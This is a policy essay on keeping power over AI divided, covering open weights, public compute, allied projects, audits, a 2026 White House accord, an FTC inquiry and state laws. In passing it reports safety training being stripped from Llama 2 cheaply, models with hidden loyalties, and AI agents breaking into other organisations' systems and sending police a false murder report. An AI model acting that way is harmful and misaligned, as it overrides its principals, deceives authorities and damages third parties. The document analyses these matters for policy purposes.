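Cheap AI also helps organisations that cannot afford a large staff. Shevin and colleagues note that CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, works with a state university to transcribe legislative hearings and find possible stories. Its reporters used the resulting database to show in 2024 that the state's Democratic legislators had voted "no" less than 1 per cent of the time since 2017. The legislators often let bills die by not voting, which made it harder for voters to hold them responsible.

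The Invisible Institute, a small journalism nonprofit in Chicago, trained its own software to sort through thousands of police misconduct files. The software found 54 complaints about how officers had handled missing-person cases. This work contributed to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. *El Vocero*, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, worked with the Associated Press on a system that turns official weather warnings into Spanish news alerts.

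Individuals can also use AI to challenge people with more money. Lynn White, a tenant in California, lost an eviction case before a jury, then used ChatGPT and another AI service to prepare her appeal. She won and avoided about $55,000 in penalties. Other people without lawyers have done worse, because chatbots sometimes invent court rulings and judges have penalised people who cited them.

None of these groups needed exclusive access to a frontier model, and the Invisible Institute did not depend on an AI company at all.

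However, wealthy opponents can use the same tools and may gain more from them. A property developer can pay for 50,000 well-drafted letters to a council when a tenants' association can send only 50. Mass letter campaigns were already a problem before chatbots. In 2017 an American regulator received 22 million public comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of them, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million using simple software. Open-weight models can produce such letters as cheaply as closed ones, and officials who can no longer tell which letters come from real people may stop reading them.

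## 2021 to 2026: proposals for keeping power over AI divided

A tenants' association and a property developer can buy the same cheap AI tools, but neither has any control over the companies that make them. Since 2021, lawmakers, researchers and some of these companies have proposed ways to divide that control. Many of these proposals ease one of the three worries about power but make another worse.

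### Separating cloud companies from model companies

In June 2021 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped the largest online platforms from owning businesses that compete with their customers, but the full House never voted on it. Lina Khan, who had argued for such separations as a scholar, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission the same month. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* later extended the idea to AI. Under a strict version, a company that rents out chips could not also sell models. Google would have to separate those two businesses, and Amazon could no longer gain by giving its own models better chips than it rents to Anthropic.

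Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906. Some railways owned coal mines and favoured their own coal, so the law barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced themselves, except timber. Three years later the Supreme Court allowed a railway to carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, which greatly weakened the rule. A rule for AI that ignored shareholdings would have the same gap, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

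The FTC began a study of those investments in 2024 (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its staff found that cloud companies had required the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's services. The study did not require anyone to change anything. The Justice Department went further in November 2024, when it asked the judge in its case against Google's search monopoly to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would harm it, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

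The main drawback of separation, as Anthropic's objection suggests, is that frontier developers need tens of billions of dollars and cloud companies are among the few investors with that much to spend. The objection is weaker now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, but a newcomer could not raise as much that way. Separation would make model companies less dependent on cloud companies, and so protect the livelihoods of people who rely on the models. It would not create more frontier firms, so a dissenter would have no more potential backers than before. A general rule would at least leave officials less to bargain over than a long case against one company would.

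Interoperability proposals are meant to make it easier for users to switch providers. In a 2021 essay, Fukuyama, Richman and Goel proposed "middleware", independent software between a platform and its users that would choose what each user sees. A union could offer its members an AI assistant of this kind, which would send each question to whichever model the union currently trusted. The idea depends on large companies giving outsiders access on fair terms, which they have little reason to do unless the law requires it. The European Union's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a rival since September 2025, and is due to ban switching charges in January 2027.

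The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also wants campaigners to organise locally. Data centres need land, water and electricity, and local protests in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in construction. This tactic withholds cooperation from companies instead of the state. It may unintentionally favour companies that already have data centres, because a ban on new ones harms them least.

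### Open weights and wide access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024) that publishing model weights would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Of the four checks, open weights mainly support independent livelihood and private backing for dissent. The same month, an agency of the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those it classes as posing a systemic risk.

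These policies permit developers to publish their models but do not require it, so the benefit to dissenters depends on companies that can decide not to publish the next one. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

Opponents worry that wide release also spreads dangerous capabilities. A company can suspend a customer who asks its closed model for help with a pathogen, but it cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded to their own computers. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that they could remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

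Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, or how much more harm people could do with them than with search engines, textbooks and existing software. They found too little research to determine that risk for most kinds of misuse. This reply becomes weaker as models improve, because a model that can do what no textbook explains adds a great deal of marginal risk.

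Another reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons when training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models kept their general abilities, and further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not fully restore the dangerous knowledge. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering would also be much harder for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

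The objection is therefore strong for a few capabilities but weak for most of civil society's uses of AI. A newspaper can search council records with a model that contains no information about viruses. Since open models trail closed ones by some months, a developer could also delay release until hospitals and banks had used the stronger closed models to fix weaknesses in their systems. But wide release does not help people check the state by refusing to cooperate with it, since the state can use published models too.

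### Public compute and public models

A public body could instead provide the chips. An American task force that began work in 2021 recommended a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to computing power and data. It would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is 4 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The government started a pilot in January 2024. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, so researchers who wanted independence from the industry still relied partly on its support.

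Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, about a third of 1 per cent of OpenAI's estimated total at the end of that year. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but the work depends on later funding. Switzerland has gone further and built a public model, Apertus, which has up to 70 billion weights. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its training data. Apertus is far from the frontier, but a small newspaper could run it without permission from a company or a ministry.

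Friedman's objection to the BBC, that critics need resources the state does not control, also applies to public ownership. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard University after the university rejected its demands, and a judge later ruled that the freeze violated the First Amendment. Officials could withdraw computing time in the same way.

Supporters can answer that a government loses this leverage once it publishes a model, because it cannot take the model back. It keeps the leverage over public chips, since researchers need continued access to them. An endowment paid in advance, with a board that ministers cannot dismiss, would offer some protection. So would several public providers, because a researcher punished by one government might get computing time in another country. Public compute therefore works best as one source among several,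 and it can support dissent only if officials do not choose the projects.

### One government-led or allied project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described a version that the United States would share with allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips.

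Belfield argues that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training, so the realistic alternatives to an allied project are projects led by large technology companies or by single countries. He expects an allied project to be more legitimate and safer than either. When he wrote, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The project would also be feasible to police, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies able to do them, while each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that his plans would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on huge amounts of compute.

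In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson opposed centralisation mainly because it would concentrate power, and considered the gain in security uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights to a foreign spy in a given year, which makes the chance that at least one does 41 per cent. A single well-guarded project with a 5 per cent chance would be much safer from spies, but it would offer no protection against the government that ran it, since the people who command the army would also control the best AI.

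Belfield proposes including allies in the project, which could again let governments block abuses by refusing to cooperate. If five allies each had a veto and an independent 30 per cent chance of blocking an abusive use, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one would block it. This works only if the leading country cannot proceed alone. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use atomic weapons against third parties without the other's consent. Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946, which Britain could not prevent, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. Allies in an AI project would need to contribute something that the United States could not replace, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips.

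### Dividing control inside companies and armies

The coups report by Tom Davidson of Forethought and others proposes leaving several frontier companies in place and making it harder for anyone to misuse their models. It recommends that auditors search models for hidden loyalties, that companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, and that armies buy from more than one supplier. Under the sharing proposal, if a president's staff had an AI system unusually good at political strategy, members of the opposition and court staff would have it too.

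Buying from several suppliers limits the damage a hidden loyalty can do. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of selling robots that secretly obey its chief executive. An army that buys from one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its robots to a plotter. If it divides its orders equally among three independent suppliers, the chance of losing all its robots falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to 14 per cent. A third might be enough for a coup, so the army also needs auditors. Having several suppliers also makes one supplier's refusal less effective, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to xAI and OpenAI.

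A government's buying power can also become a means of control. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company that does not want to maintain two versions of a model may change the one that everyone uses.

Other proposals concern the models' behaviour. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials should, and that governments should not use agents without this training. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such training would restore some of the refusals lost when software replaces clerks and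 soldiers.

It is hard to judge whether an order is illegal before carrying it out. The president's lawyers may approve an order that a court would later reject, and a model that refused the order anyway would give its developer's view of the law great weight. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal can work for clear cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament before a vote. It now faces another obstacle in the United States, where the Pentagon might classify such training as a supply chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

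Auditors looking for hidden loyalties need to see a model before its release, and some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research finding that regulators concentrate on deployment and later stages, after developers have made the main design choices. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuous access, could follow a model throughout its training. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But if the company can end the arrangement, an evaluator who finds something embarrassing can only publicize it.

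### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it is one page long. Each company agreed to have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems;
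2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose a lenient auditor or an easy test. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), but Congress had not done so by the start of December.

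Even with stronger enforcement, the four layers would address models that misbehave but would not limit what a chief executive or a president may ask a well-behaved model to do.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* describes an interview in which Clayton nevertheless called the government "the cop on the beat" and said the force was considering mandatory incident reporting. The force's recommendations are due after 120 days, in early 2027.

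One of Clayton's deputies is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and Hegseth is also a member of the force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A company that reports an incident is therefore reporting it to officials who have already tried to punish one of the signatories. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the force lacks Congress's backing.

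The accord's fourth layer relies on directors who can resist pressure, but directors who are independent of a company's managers can still give way to a president who decides where the company's chips may go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump personally lobbied the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

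### The FTC inquiry

The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. The inquiry is about harm to consumers and follows incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Unlike the 2024 study, it does not focus on who owns the companies or supplies their chips.

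Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its application to sell shares, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company and had set no public date for the testimony. An inquiry does not mean anyone has broken the law, and neither company yet has to change its models because of this one.

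The incidents gave the FTC good reason to investigate. One of Anthropic's models, for example, sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a deputy head of Trump's task force, and Trump had removed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025. Anthropic told investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. OpenAI received similar demands, which counts against the idea that the FTC singled Anthropic out. If the inquiry ends in a settlement, its terms will be better evidence of the motive, because a duty to report break-ins would address the harm and a promise to accept the Pentagon's contract terms would not.

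Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, an independent group that both companies had used to examine their incidents. Investigators may need an evaluator's records to find out what a company knew. But a small evaluator could become more cautious about what it writes down if a government it does not trust may read it.

### Audits and safety reports required by law

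California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small for a frontier firm, though a public lawsuit might hurt it more.

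The law requires a large developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but not to hire any. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. The law defines catastrophic risks by deaths and damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so a company could comply fully while helping a government agency watch journalists.

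Congress may limit what states can require of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Because the bill refers to "new" obligations, its effect on existing laws in California and Illinois is open to dispute. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill into a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full revised text was not public at the end of that month. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

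The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which the association's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most. His point applies better to AI laws other than the rules on frontier models, which exempt almost all small businesses through a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS) reports a middle position from the country's governors, who would make the federal government responsible for national and international risks and leave the protection of consumers, workers and children to the states.

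Dividing regulation among 50 state legislatures also makes it harder for a company or a president to control. With a single federal law, a company that wants to weaken it only has to win over Congress, and a president who wants to use it against the company only has to control one agency. State attorneys general answer to different voters. This arrangement is closer to Montesquieu's intermediate powers than to dispersed property, and it works only if the states have the staff to understand what the companies tell them.

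### Limits on what the state may do with AI

Laws can also restrain the state directly, however many companies there are. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Senator Wyden and others introduced in 2021, would have stopped government agencies from buying personal data without a court order, but it stalled in the Senate in 2024. In May 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a similar law, though it does not bind federal agencies. The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. It makes exceptions for serious crimes and does not apply to national security.

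Such laws address companies' sale of personal data to the state, which the other remedies do little to stop. A ban covers every seller and protects people without property or rich supporters.

A government can choose to break the law, and secret surveillance is hard to discover. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that officers had received live alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 facial-recognition cameras, apparently in breach of the city's rules. Reporters could judge the police against those rules even though the rules had not prevented the alerts.

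A law is harder to ignore if people outside the government can enforce it. Since 2008, Illinois has let individuals sue private companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union and groups that work with survivors of domestic violence and with immigrants sued Clearview AI under this law, because it had built a facial-recognition database from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to most private companies nationwide, and not to sell to the Illinois police for five years. The law does not cover the police, so the groups limited police access to the database by suing the company that sold it.

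The new Congress may add another kind of outside scrutiny. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and according to Lau and colleagues, incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate subjects including AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties with industry. Hearings can expose a secret arrangement, but forbidding it would require a new law, which Trump could veto.

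### How the remedies affect one another

Some proposals work better together. Auditing models gives an agency a means of pressing companies, but a law can reduce that power by limiting the agency to specified dangers and letting companies appeal. Other proposals conflict. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models leaves critics more dependent on closed ones, which increases the need for rules on when a company may cut off a customer. The table compares each proposal's likely effect on the three worries.

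| Proposal | Firms ruling citizens | Firms capturing government | Government capturing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating clouds from models, and interoperability | Helps, because customers can leave more easily | Helps a little, though separate firms can still lobby together | Mixed: firms depend less on one landlord, but a long antitrust case gives officials leverage |
| Open-weight models | Helps, because nobody can cut users off | Helps a little, by weakening threats to withdraw service | Mixed: critics keep their tools, but the state can bypass a firm that refuses |
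| Public compute and models | Helps, by offering an alternative | Mixed: less reliance on firms, unless they supply the chips | Does not protect firms, and gives officials a hold over researchers unless funding is independent |
| A single government-led project | Replaces the firms' power with the state's | May worsen it, if the state comes to rely on one group of contractors | Worsens it most, though allied vetoes could help |
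| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | Helps, if they can publish what they find | Worsens it if large firms write standards that newcomers cannot afford | Worsens it if officials choose the auditors or can punish them |
| Sharing top capabilities with several institutions | Helps a little | Helps, because a firm's leaders lose exclusive use | Helps, if courts and the opposition get access too |
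| Government purchases from several suppliers | Little effect | Helps, because no firm can hold the state to ransom | Worsens it, because the state can replace a firm that refuses |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Helps a little | Helps against a company head who seeks power | Helps in clear cases, if the government accepts such models |
| Bans on buying data and on some surveillance | Little effect, because firms can still collect the data | Little effect | Helps, if outsiders can enforce them |
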